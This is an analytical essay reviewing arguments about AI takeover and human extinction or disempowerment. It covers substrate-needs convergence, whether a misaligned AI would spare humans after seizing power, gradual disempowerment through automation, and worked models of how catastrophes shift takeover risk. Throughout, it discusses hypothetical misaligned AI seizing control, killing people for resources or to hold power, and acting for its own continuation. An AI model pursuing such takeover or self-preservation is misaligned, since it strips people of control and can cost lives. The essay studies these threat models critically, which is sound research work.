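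Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that machines able to maintain themselves indefinitely as a complete system would eventually make Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals their makers gave them. *Substrate Needs Convergence* summarises this theory, using "substrate" to mean the physical material that a system is made of. Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* presents the argument in three steps.

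1. No control method can constrain most of the effects that interacting AI components have on their surroundings.
2. Some of these effects help to maintain or copy the hardware that produced them, so they become more common.
3. Artificial hardware needs different conditions from living things, so these effects push the environment outside the range in which people can survive.

For example, some automated factories might give off a waste gas that happens to slow rust. Their machines would last longer than others, so the AI would copy their design more often, and after many generations most factories would give off the gas. If the gas were also poisonous, it would kill people even though no AI planned to harm them. *How ‘Human-Human’ dynamics give way to ‘Human-AI’ and then ‘AI-AI’ dynamics*, which presents Landry's reasoning, adds that people would feel overwhelming pressure to keep the systems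 running. It concludes that if such AI continues to exist, changes to the environment will eventually kill all humans.

The mechanism is plausible, and good intentions alone would not remove the danger. But Landry and Ellen claim that extinction is unavoidable, which is much harder to show. In a discussion of *The control problem*, a critic asked why extinction was logically necessary, since machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that the theory is about effects that accumulate without robots explicitly planning them. Another reader of Ellen's post pointed out that an AI could foresee the problem and copy itself onto biological hardware, whose needs might be closer to people's.

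The first step of the argument is also too weak to support the conclusion. To keep people alive, an AI would need to control only its lethal effects on the world, not most of its effects. A thermostat can keep a room comfortable while controlling hardly any of a boiler's effects. An AI could measure the air and water continuously and close any factory that made them dangerous. Natural selection among machines depends on variation between copies, which could be small because digital designs can be copied and checked far more accurately than genes.

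Landry and Ellen could reply that any such safeguard will fail sooner or later. If the chance of a fatal failure stayed at 0.1 percent a year, people would have a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. But if the annual risk started at 0.1 percent and halved every century as the safeguards improved, they would have about an 82 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Extinction is inevitable only if the risk falls too slowly or not at all, and the three steps do not establish that.

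### The cost of sparing people

If an AI took over and ignored people, the neglect alone would probably not kill everyone. Many people would starve if machines stopped supplying them with fertiliser and fuel, but humans lived without industry for most of their history. Some could survive unless the AI also made the environment unlivable and did nothing to protect them.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects an AI that is completely indifferent to people to kill them. He argues that living things contain energy and materials such an AI could use, and that it could harvest life on Earth as well as the Sun. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, Earth would freeze. People might also build another superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent it. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after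 the invention of the car and which remain mostly because some people like them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied beneath Soares's post that the discussion should start with numbers. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. The main drawback of sparing them would be a delay, since the AI would have to expand its industry more carefully to keep Earth livable. He expected the delay to be closer to a month than a year. If the resources within an AI's reach shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it less than one part in 100 billion of them.

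Keeping people alive would take so little of an AI's resources that even a very weak preference for doing so would matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife and honouring gods that most other people do not believe in. Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it, because minds seem to acquire preferences in messy ways. It might also preserve people in case it later met aliens who would reward it for doing so.

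Another participant in the discussion addressed the danger of a rival superintelligence, calculating that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone safely would presumably also have the resources to supervise them.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not have a reason to spare Earth just because it could do so with little sacrifice. An AI that built a shell around the Sun to collect its energy would forgo about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to a stranger asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18, the same share of his $170 billion fortune, and says Arnault would not send it.

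Yudkowsky is right that an AI needs some motive to spare people, however few resources that would take. But his analogy, in which Bernard Arnault is asked for $77.18, exaggerates how strong the motive must be. Arnault needs a policy of refusing strangers because giving that much to everyone on Earth would cost more than $600 billion. He might well spend $77 once on something he cared about very slightly, and an AI would have only one Earth to spare.

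Soares and Christiano agree more than their exchange suggests. Christiano accepts that a completely indifferent AI could kill everyone for resources, although he thinks this is less likely than several other causes of extinction. Soares says his post concerns only indifferent AI and does not try to show that AI will be indifferent. He expects indifference because he thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that survives as it becomes far more intelligent, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

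Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something rather like humans. But he thinks it might replace actual people with an "improved" version, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals. He counts that as death. This is a serious objection to relying on an AI's vague fondness for people, because the beings that best fit what it likes about humans may not include anyone now alive. The objection is less persuasive if the AI simply prefers to leave existing people alone.

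### When a slight preference is not enough

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that protecting people would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and that this would reduce an AI's long-run resources by well under a billionth. But he describes three conditions in which a slight preference for human survival would not be enough to save people.

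An AI might be impatient. If it values a reward next year 10 percent less than the same reward now, a month's delay lowers the reward's value by about 0.8 percent, or 8 million times a billionth. But impatience would also make a takeover less attractive.

If several AIs are competing, one that delays its growth to protect people could lose nearly everything, whereas a single ruling AI would lose almost nothing. For example, if two AIs control equal industries that double every week and one pauses for a month, its rival's industry will be about 20 times larger. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. Soares disagrees because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage too quickly for a long struggle. If he is right, that AI could spare people without the risk of falling behind a rival, which is the largest obstacle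 to sparing them.

An AI that placed a small value on keeping people alive might also never get around to doing it. Human organisations are usually bad at carrying out very small priorities unrelated to their main work, since even a task that takes few resources needs somebody to plan and remember it. Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is possible but unlikely for an AI managing an enormous industrial expansion.

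Survival could also take forms that few people would choose. Greenblatt notes that preserving Earth takes more resources than keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boil, and a shelter may take far more than storing digital copies of their minds. An AI that cared very little about people might choose whichever option used the fewest resources. He counts copying a person's mind as death if that person, on reflection, would not accept being copied.

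His overall estimate is a 25 percent chance of extinction within 300 years, assuming that misaligned AI has seized effectively all power.

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill or transform people | 4% |
| The takeover itself and the effort to hold on to power | 5% |
| Total | About 25% |

He expects about half of all living people to die, since many could be killed even if the species survived. A weaker AI might be deadlier than a stronger one, because it would be less able to secure control without killing people. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

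These figures depend heavily on how likely an AI is to care at all about human survival. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that it would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and an 85 percent chance that such a motive would be enough. Together, these give a 72 percent chance that the motive exists and works. That leaves a 28 percent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, which he lowers to about 25 percent to account for AIs that do not want rapid growth. One reader of his post put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With everything else unchanged, that would raise the chance of mass death from industry to roughly 90 percent.

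In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts a different assumption, that people would stand by while an AI's industry gradually killed them. He argues that they would fight back, and he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. His estimate of the share of people who would die after a takeover is about 89 percent, far above Greenblatt's 50 percent.

Resistance would matter most before the AI's control was secure. At that stage, even an AI that meant to spare people might kill many of them to prevent a counterattack. People would find it hard to trust the AI's promise to leave them unharmed if they stopped fighting, because of Fearon's commitment problem.

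## How humans could lose control without a fight

People would have nobody to fight if control passed to AI through ordinary decisions by firms, governments and consumers. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system sought power or suddenly became far more capable. It would only require AI to keep improving and organisations to keep choosing it over people because it worked better or cost less.

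### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people make deliberate choices, such as voting or refusing to buy a product, and partly because these systems have always needed people to run them. Companies need workers; governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers; and a song or a religion disappears unless people pass it on. People can easily overlook how much this need protects them, because no society has ever existed without it.

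AI could make people unnecessary in one system after another. Firms would replace their workers with AI, and later the managers who decide what to produce. People would then earn less and have less influence over what firms make. AI could also do most of a government's administration, perhaps very efficiently, but leave the public little room to take part. In culture, it could supply most news and entertainment, and even companionship. Material that held people's attention would spread, whether or not it did them any good.

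Today, people often use one of these systems to correct another. Voters can elect a government that stops companies from polluting a river, and journalists can expose a government that lies. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such checks would weaken together. For example, rich AI companies could influence lawmakers, looser laws would let those companies automate more, and AI-made media would shape what voters thought of these changes.

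*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of AI could lead to the loss of paid jobs and eventually leave people unable to afford basic necessities. Testing AI models before release would do little to prevent this, so the paper looks for much of the remedy in how societies adopt AI and whether they provide for people who lose their income.

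### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on AI and other capital. It spends 20 on schools and hospitals, without which people would earn only half as much. If it cut this spending, it would save 20 but lose 40 in wage taxes. Now suppose AI takes over most jobs. The government still collects 100, but only 20 of it comes from wages. Cutting the same spending would now save 20 and lose only 10. A government that cared only about its budget would stop paying for these services once wage taxes brought in less than 40.

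Real governments also care about elections, but the same change could weaken elections too. If a government gets most of its income from a few AI companies, they can pay for media that supports their position and threaten to move abroad unless it taxes and regulates them lightly. The companies then use the lighter regulation to automate the remaining jobs, which further reduces revenue from wage taxes. If AI also does most police and military work, the government no longer needs soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

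*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to rentier states, which earn most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has made many citizens comfortable without giving them much say in government. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

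The paper proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models process, while governments still have a reason to care about citizens. The tax could pay for public services when taxes on wages no longer can. But it would also make the state depend on AI revenue, which is the change the paper warns about. Citizens would be safer if the law gave them a direct claim to the money.

Wages might not fall that far. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) found that, in its simulations, workers receive about 40 percent of total income if few new tasks for people appear and about 60 percent if many do. The simulations can't predict which will happen, but they imply that mass automation does not by itself make human work worthless.

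### Many small disruptions and one shock

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the economy could run smoothly while people lost influence over it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is more concerned with a breakdown. She distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt catastrophe, such as one caused by a superintelligence. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

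Her example is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are nearly everywhere. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has failed to make up for the lost wages, partly because companies resisted the necessary taxes. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Surveillance discourages people from criticising their governments. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

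None of these problems would end civilisation on its own. In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots break out. People no longer trust the same sources of information, so they can't agree on a response, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Without the earlier problems, the same attack might have been a terrible but temporary disaster.

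A simple model shows what this scenario requires. Suppose that AI adds an amount of damage $a$ to society every year, and that people repair a share $r$ of all the accumulated damage. The damage will settle at

$$D = \frac{a}{r}$$

If AI adds 3 units of damage a year and people repair half of the damage each year, the damage settles at 6. If unemployment and distrust reduce repairs to a quarter, it settles at 12, even though AI does no more harm each year than before. A society that could survive a large shock only while the damage was below 10 would then no longer be able to survive one. But if people respond to growing problems by repairing more, the damage may never reach 10.

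Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, partly because the same connections delivered vaccines and supplies. Her scenario plausibly explains how a collapse could spread, but gives much less reason to think survivors could never rebuild.

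Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Such monitoring seems sensible even if her hypothesis is wrong. But she does not say how much damage would be too much, and the hypothesis will be hard to test until somebody does.

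### The missing opposition

Both accounts describe societies that slide towards disaster with little organised opposition. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this makes the accounts implausible. He objects that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas people who dislike a change often organise to stop it.

How people respond to AI depends on what they believe about it as well as on what it does. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was a bad business decision.

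Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI, and activists have held hunger strikes and tried to corrupt companies' training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than farm labourers did. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence to it.

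He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has strong protections for workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. AI could therefore spread at different speeds and with different results.

The "social singularity" of his title is an upheaval caused by people expecting a technological singularity, the point at which AI advances beyond human control or understanding. The upheaval could come first and prevent the technological singularity. If enough people believe a prediction that AI will soon make them powerless, their reaction might keep it from coming true.

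These objections do not address the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that people lose bargaining power when nobody needs their work. Jedlička's examples tend to support that step. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and they lived in an economy that still needed plenty of workers. A strike by people whom AI has already replaced would not cost their former employers anything.

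His criticism is stronger against the later steps, in which each check on AI weakens, nobody seriously tries to restore it, and the loss of control becomes global. Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution. That might be true once machines do most of the policing, but not while governments still depend on human police and soldiers. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people resist early enough. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that it might then be too late.

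In terms of the model above, Jedlička argues that people would raise $r$, the rate of repair. But social conflict can also raise $a$. A civil war over AI would be unlikely to help a society survive a blackout, and he notes that a failed revolt may strengthen the people it was meant to remove. Some of the other forces he describes would make resistance less likely. He cites an experiment in which children grew attached within days to robots that could not speak. Adults who have relied on AI companions since childhood might oppose anyone who wanted to restrict them.

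Differences between countries are a harder problem for the gradual argument. If even one large country kept its people in charge, humanity as a whole would not have lost control. But that country would have to stay independent of neighbours whose automated economies and armies might be far stronger than its own.

### Owners, voters and aligned AI

If AI systems never revolted, people would still own the companies and elect the governments. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether leaders and owners would lose their power if AI systems did what they were told. A company's owner can already dismiss a manager who ignores instructions, and replacing an obedient AI should be easier.

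One reply is that owners can become richer while their influence shrinks. Suppose a family's savings grow by 5 percent a year while an economy driven by AI grows by 20 percent. After 20 years, the family has 2.7 times as much money, but its share of the economy has fallen by 93 percent. This could easily happen if the fastest-growing firms did not sell shares to the public. In a debate prompted by the blog post *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one commenter compared people to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who could have tried to halt the industrial revolution to protect their relative power.

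Ownership could also become more concentrated. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models an economy in which AI companies' profits from market power start at about an eighth of total output. If their market power grows, those profits rise towards a quarter of output or more, and foreign investors come to own nearly all of the country's capital. A government could tax these profits, but if AI companies responded by supplying less, output would fall to about 78 percent of its untaxed level. In the simulation, taxes on wealth reduced inequality, while taxes on flows such as income left it as high as it would be with no policy.

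Voting may protect people better than the rentier comparison implies. Pensioners do little paid work and hardly ever serve as soldiers, yet in most democracies they receive generous public support because they vote. But workers also have their own reasons to support pensioners, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether votes alone would protect people if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

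*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might handle difficult problems much better. It could even give people more effective control over their circumstances, so refusing to use it might be a serious mistake. Anyone worried about losing influence could ask an AI which policies to oppose.

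An AI could faithfully pursue a company's profits or a ministry's targets and still harm the public, because companies and ministries serve the public imperfectly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams could drive all-human teams out of business if they work faster, even if their output reflects human values less well. *Who's in Charge?* does not treat all deference to AI as a problem, since following good advice can be reasonable.

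Competition might also favor companies that take people out of decisions, since a company that consults them about every decision could lose to one that lets its AI act immediately. But an AI could run a company at full speed and still leave its owners free to decide what to do with the profits, so keeping them in charge would put the company at little competitive disadvantage. This is a good answer for owners, but it doesn't help people who own nothing.

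If alignment works very well, a few people are more likely to end up controlling everything than AI is to gradually disempower humanity. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most convincing if alignment only partly succeeds, making AI reliable enough for organisations to keep adopting it but not reliable enough to protect the public. That is quite plausible, since commercial products seldom have to meet a higher standard than their buyers demand.

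The commenter who mentioned the aristocrats thinks peaceful disempowerment would not necessarily be bad, because AI systems might deserve control over the future just as human children do. But parents usually expect their children to care about them, and nothing in the gradual scenario ensures that AI would.

### Could people take control back?

Even if people handed over too much control, they might notice and take it back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore regards AI takeovers and human coups as more urgent, since it may be too late to respond once those dangers are obvious. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns, however, that human control could decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have already given up their authority.

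*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a reversible arrangement could become irreversible. Once AI allocates resources quickly, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more. People then lose the skills they no longer use, and can't challenge the system's decisions without them. Each step is plausible, but the paper doesn't test the proposed sequence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every link in such a chain needs its own evidence.

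The loss of skills is probably the most serious obstacle to taking work back from AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies that replace staff with AI save money now by using up the expertise they will need later. Junior jobs are especially important because people become experts by doing them. Suppose a power company's engineers are spread evenly across ages and each works for 40 years. If it stops hiring beginners today, half of its engineers will have left after 20 years and all of them after 40. For the first 20 years it could probably train replacements, although the remaining engineers would be less useful as teachers if they had not done the work for a decade. After 40 years it would have to train people using manuals or the AI it was trying to replace.

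A gradual loss of control gives people more time to respond than a takeover would, but it also makes it tempting to delay. In any one year, employers who hire no beginners save money and cause no visible harm.

### How much people have handed over

Evidence for gradual disempowerment would have to show that people are losing influence, not just that AI is widely used. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments are likely to become less responsive to the public as taxes on wages supply less of their revenue, even where elections continue unchanged. Their research priorities include identifying when AI stops helping people and starts displacing their influence, and when that loss becomes critical. Researchers could look for both points by following the same institutions over many years.

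The most obvious measures of delegation count how much work AI does. One is the share of a company's code that AI writes, which doesn't show who makes the decisions. An engineer who chooses what to build and rejects bad results may have as much control as one who types every line, while an engineer who approves everything without reading it has very little.

The share of research that AI leads would come closer to measuring control, but the figure would depend on who decided what counts as leading. If a company let its own models judge, and they overestimated their contribution, the figure would be too high. OpenAI's success rates for agents on research tasks avoid this problem, but they measure only how much the agents can finish without help, not who chose the tasks or could overrule the results.

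Surveys of business adoption can cover far more of the economy. But a count of firms that use AI can't distinguish one that uses it to draft letters from one that lets it set prices and choose whom to hire.

None of these measures shows whether people could take the work back. A company that had automated most of its coding might be able to resume it within a month, while a hospital that had automated only its staff rota might find that nobody remembered how to draw one up. Organisations could test this by working without the system for a trial period. They could also record how often employees overrule the system and whether the decision then changes.

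## How to tell whether a catastrophe raises or lowers the risk

A nuclear war or societal collapse could raise the risk of displacement by destroying the organisations people would need to take work back from AI. It could also lower the risk by destroying the industry needed to build AI. Describing only one of these effects therefore doesn't settle whether the overall risk would rise or fall.

### What counts as a risk factor

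In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord measures a risk factor by asking how much total existential risk would fall if that factor were removed from the coming century. He guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of the total, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total at one in six, so a tenth of it is between one and two percentage points. That is far more than the risk from asteroids, even though an asteroid could kill everyone directly and a war probably would not.

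These contributions can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose the total risk is 10 percent, and 6 points of it come from disasters that require both hostile governments and weak institutions. Removing either factor would eliminate all 6 points, so each accounts for 60 percent of the risk. Together the two shares come to 120 percent because the same 6 points are counted twice.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, count something as a risk factor even if it only makes people less able to respond to a danger. Ord calls something that lowers the risk a "security factor", and a catastrophe could in principle be one for AI. He also worried that people would use these ideas to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, since almost everything affects existential risk a little. It is therefore much easier to show that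 a catastrophe could affect the risk from AI than to show that the effect is large.

Ord's estimate for great-power war covers the threat of war as well as war itself. Countries that fear a war build weapons and cooperate less even if the war never comes, and his button would end that too. The threat of war and an actual war could even have opposite effects on AI risk. Fear of war might speed up a race to build AI, while a war might stop the race by destroying the chip plants.

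### Correlation and cause

Takeovers might be more common in futures with a nuclear war even if the war did nothing to cause them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord distinguishes changes in a risk from changes in what we know about it. His estimate of the existential risk from climate change fell for both reasons. People were emitting less carbon than the worst projections had assumed, which reduced the risk. Scientists also found that extreme warming from a given amount of carbon was less likely than they had thought, which showed only that the risk had been lower all along.

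News of a war could be evidence in the same way. Suppose that half of all possible futures contain an intense race to build AI. War breaks out in 10 percent of the futures with a race and in 2 percent of the others. AI takes over in 20 percent of the futures with a race and 5 percent of those without one, whether or not there is a war. Out of 1,000 futures, 60 have a war, and 50 of those also have a race. AI takes over in 17.5 percent of the futures with a war and 12.2 percent of those without one.

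In this example, preventing the race would prevent most of the takeovers, but preventing the wars would prevent none. To find the effect of a war, one has to compare futures with and without a war in which the race was equally intense beforehand. The prospect of superintelligence could also cause a war, if a government started one because it expected a rival to build superintelligence first.

### State risks and transition risks

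A catastrophe that delays AI would also change how long people are exposed to other dangers. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains the relevant distinction, which Bostrom seems to have introduced. A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. For example, unless people can deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. People run a transition risk once, when they pass from one situation to another, and delaying the transition may make it safer or more dangerous. (Bostrom's term was "step risk", and as *a simple model of agi deployment risk* notes, "transition risk" is Ord's name for the same thing.)

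McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated how delaying superintelligence by a year would change each kind of risk. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guessed that alignment would take about 50 years to solve, so each year of research would remove one percentage point. For the other dangers he used Ord's estimates, in which natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics total about 0.32 percent per century, or 0.003 percent per year.

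Future technologies other than AI are a much larger danger. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other risks from human activity, including unforeseen ones, combine to about 8 percent over the century. If that risk were spread evenly, a year's delay would have these effects:

| Source of risk | Effect of a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | −1 |
| State risks | +0.003 |
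| Other new technologies | About +0.08 |

McAleese thinks people could safely wait 1,000 years to build superintelligence if state risks were the only other danger. He would not recommend waiting that long in practice, because somebody might develop another dangerous technology in the meantime. The best argument for building an aligned superintelligence sooner is that it could protect people from such technologies.

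The figure of one point a year is little more than a guess. McAleese expected the easiest discoveries to come first, but thought a growing number of researchers and more relevant experiments would make up for this. If each year of research instead removed 2 percent of the remaining risk, the first year would still remove one point, but the risk after 50 years would be 18 percent rather than zero. Even then, waiting would reduce total risk for about 120 years if the other figures stayed the same. The direction of McAleese's result is therefore more reliable than its size. There was little other evidence to check it against. In *Forecasting thread*, elifland (2022) knew of no survey asking how the risk from AI depends on when it arrives.

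A delay caused by a catastrophe would probably be much less useful than the one McAleese considered. In his calculation, alignment researchers work throughout the extra year. After a nuclear war, many of them might be dead or occupied with growing food, and the survivors might have no advanced models to study. McAleese notes that many alignment experiments require AI models, and that the work is more relevant when the models resemble the eventual superintelligence. Twenty years without electricity would delay AI by about twenty years but might produce no progress on alignment.

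The calculation also assumes that people face the danger from AI only once, because an aligned superintelligence would prevent all later disasters. But people might instead keep building new systems, any of which could attempt a takeover. A 0.2 percent annual chance of a successful takeover would add up to almost 10 percent over 50 years. Like the danger from nuclear weapons, this danger would continue after people had learned to build the technology. A catastrophe could raise or lower the annual risk long after the first advanced AI had arrived.

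### How a catastrophe could affect AI

For AI to take over, people must build it and it must then gain control. A catastrophe could make people less likely to build it, but make it more likely to gain control if they do.

The most direct effect of a large catastrophe would be to delay AI, because developers could run short of chips, electricity and experts. Scarcity might also make AI safer once it arrived. McAleese considers cheap and plentiful hardware dangerous because it would let many small teams build superintelligence, some without the money for safety work, and inspectors would find it harder to keep track of them. If chips were scarce, only a few large and visible projects could compete. But the knowledge of how to build AI might survive even if the chip factories didn't. Developers could then make very rapid progress once they had chips again, which would leave them less time to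 learn from weaker systems.

Fear and rivalry could speed up AI development. McAleese expects worse relations between countries to increase technological competition, and thinks people in a badly damaged world might be "desperate to try anything that might solve the problem". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that even the belief that there is an AI arms race could discourage safety precautions and international coordination. People can develop a technology quickly in an emergency. No earlier vaccine had taken less than ten years to develop, according to Ord, but several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year of the outbreak. A government at war might put the same effort into military AI if it still had the industry to build it.

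Damaged institutions would probably oversee AI less well. Inspectors need laboratories to let them in, and courts need someone to enforce their decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may both prevent AI disasters and help people recover from them, so one catastrophe could weaken both defences. But undamaged institutions can also fail. Ord thought highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control before the pandemic, and both disappointed him. One explanation he had heard was that their skills had declined over decades of little use.

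Emergencies would also give people good reasons to delegate to AI. A government that had lost half its officials might let an AI ration food and fuel because people would otherwise starve. That could be the right decision, but it would also make the AI much harder to switch off. This could happen only if capable AI already existed and its data centres still had power.

Survivors might instead become more cautious about dangerous technology, though the experience of Covid-19 is discouraging. Ord had thought that a clear danger would unite humanity, but found that the unity lasted only a few months before people divided along the usual political and national lines. Many experts expected governments to overspend on preparing for the next pandemic and then lose interest, but Ord found the spending disappointing from the start in both Britain and the United States. Risky research on viruses also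 continued much as before, even though he describes credible investigations as about evenly split on whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic.

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might teach people more than Covid-19 did, but the lesson might not be about AI. Survivors of a nuclear war would have an obvious reason to get rid of nuclear weapons, but much less reason to restrict AI unless it had helped cause the war. Some might conclude that machines would have made better decisions than their leaders.

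### A worked example

Some illustrative numbers show how these effects can combine. Suppose that, without a catastrophe, people build advanced AI this century with probability 0.9, and that it then takes over with probability 0.10. The risk of takeover is

$$0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.09$$

Now suppose that a catastrophe reduces the chance of building AI this century to 0.6, because industry needs decades to recover, but raises the chance of takeover to 0.15, because rivalry is worse and oversight is weaker. The risk is

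$$0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.09$$

The two effects cancel out exactly, so someone interested only in this century would conclude that the catastrophe made no difference. But survivors who have not built AI by 2100 may still build it later. If they eventually do so with probability 0.9, the risk rises to

$$0.9 \times 0.15 = 0.135$$

Over a shorter period, the catastrophe would seem to lower the risk. Suppose the chance of building AI by 2050 is 0.6 without the catastrophe and 0.2 with it.

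| Period | Risk without the catastrophe | Risk after the catastrophe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2050 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| To 2100 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| All time | 0.09 | 0.135 | +0.045 |

(The bottom row assumes that a world without the catastrophe either builds AI by 2100 or never does.)

Two people could therefore accept every number in the example and still disagree about whether the catastrophe raises or lowers the risk, if they have different periods in mind. A delay of several decades is valuable in itself to someone who cares about people alive today, but to someone who cares about humanity's long-term future, it matters only if people use the time to make AI safer or never build AI at all.

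In the example, worse conditions add five percentage points to the chance of takeover. If the delay lasted 30 years, alignment research would have to lower that chance by a sixth of a point a year to cancel this out. At McAleese's rate of one point a year, five years of research would be enough. A society that had lost most of its universities and chip plants might not manage even a sixth of a point a year. If the survivors became more cautious and the chance of takeover fell to 0.08, the risk over all time would be 0.072, lower than without the catastrophe.

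The effect on overall risk also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If its probability is 0.05, it adds

$$0.05 \times (0.135 - 0.09) = 0.00225$$

or about 0.2 percentage points, raising the total from 9 percent to about 9.2 percent. This is the amount that pressing Ord's button would remove. The catastrophe makes a takeover half as likely again if it happens, but it contributes little to the total because it probably won't happen. Ord's figure for great-power war is several times larger, partly because it includes the effects of the threat of war in futures where no war breaks out, and partly because it covers every kind of existential risk.

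A catastrophe that lowers the risk of AI takeover can still make things worse overall. For example, one that killed everyone would reduce the risk to zero. Decisions about how much to spend on preventing nuclear war or collapse should therefore count the direct harm as well as the effect on takeover risk. In most cases, the millions or billions of deaths would be reason enough to prevent the catastrophe.

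### Before AI, alongside it and after self-sufficiency

The example assumes that the catastrophe happens before anyone has built advanced AI. A catastrophe at that stage can delay AI by decades, and the survivors will decide how to build it. But the time left before advanced AI may be short. If a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance over a century, spread evenly, and advanced AI is five years away, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is about 0.25 percent. If AI is 50 years away, the chance is about 2.5 percent. These figures would be too low if the approach of advanced AI made war more likely.

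If the catastrophe comes while AI still depends on people, it would harm AI as well as people, because the machines would lose technicians, spare parts and electricity. For example, if chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, only half of those that survived the catastrophe would still work after three years without new ones. A misaligned AI that cared about its own future would therefore have a strong reason to prevent the catastrophe.

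But survivors might also depend on the AI more than before, for instance to run what remained of the power grid. A takeover would then be easier but less useful to the AI, since the surviving industry might not be able to keep it running. Permanent disempowerment seems more likely than extinction at this stage, because the AI would need people to rebuild. How much this period matters depends on its length, which could be only a few years if Cotra is right about automation or several decades if Lee is.

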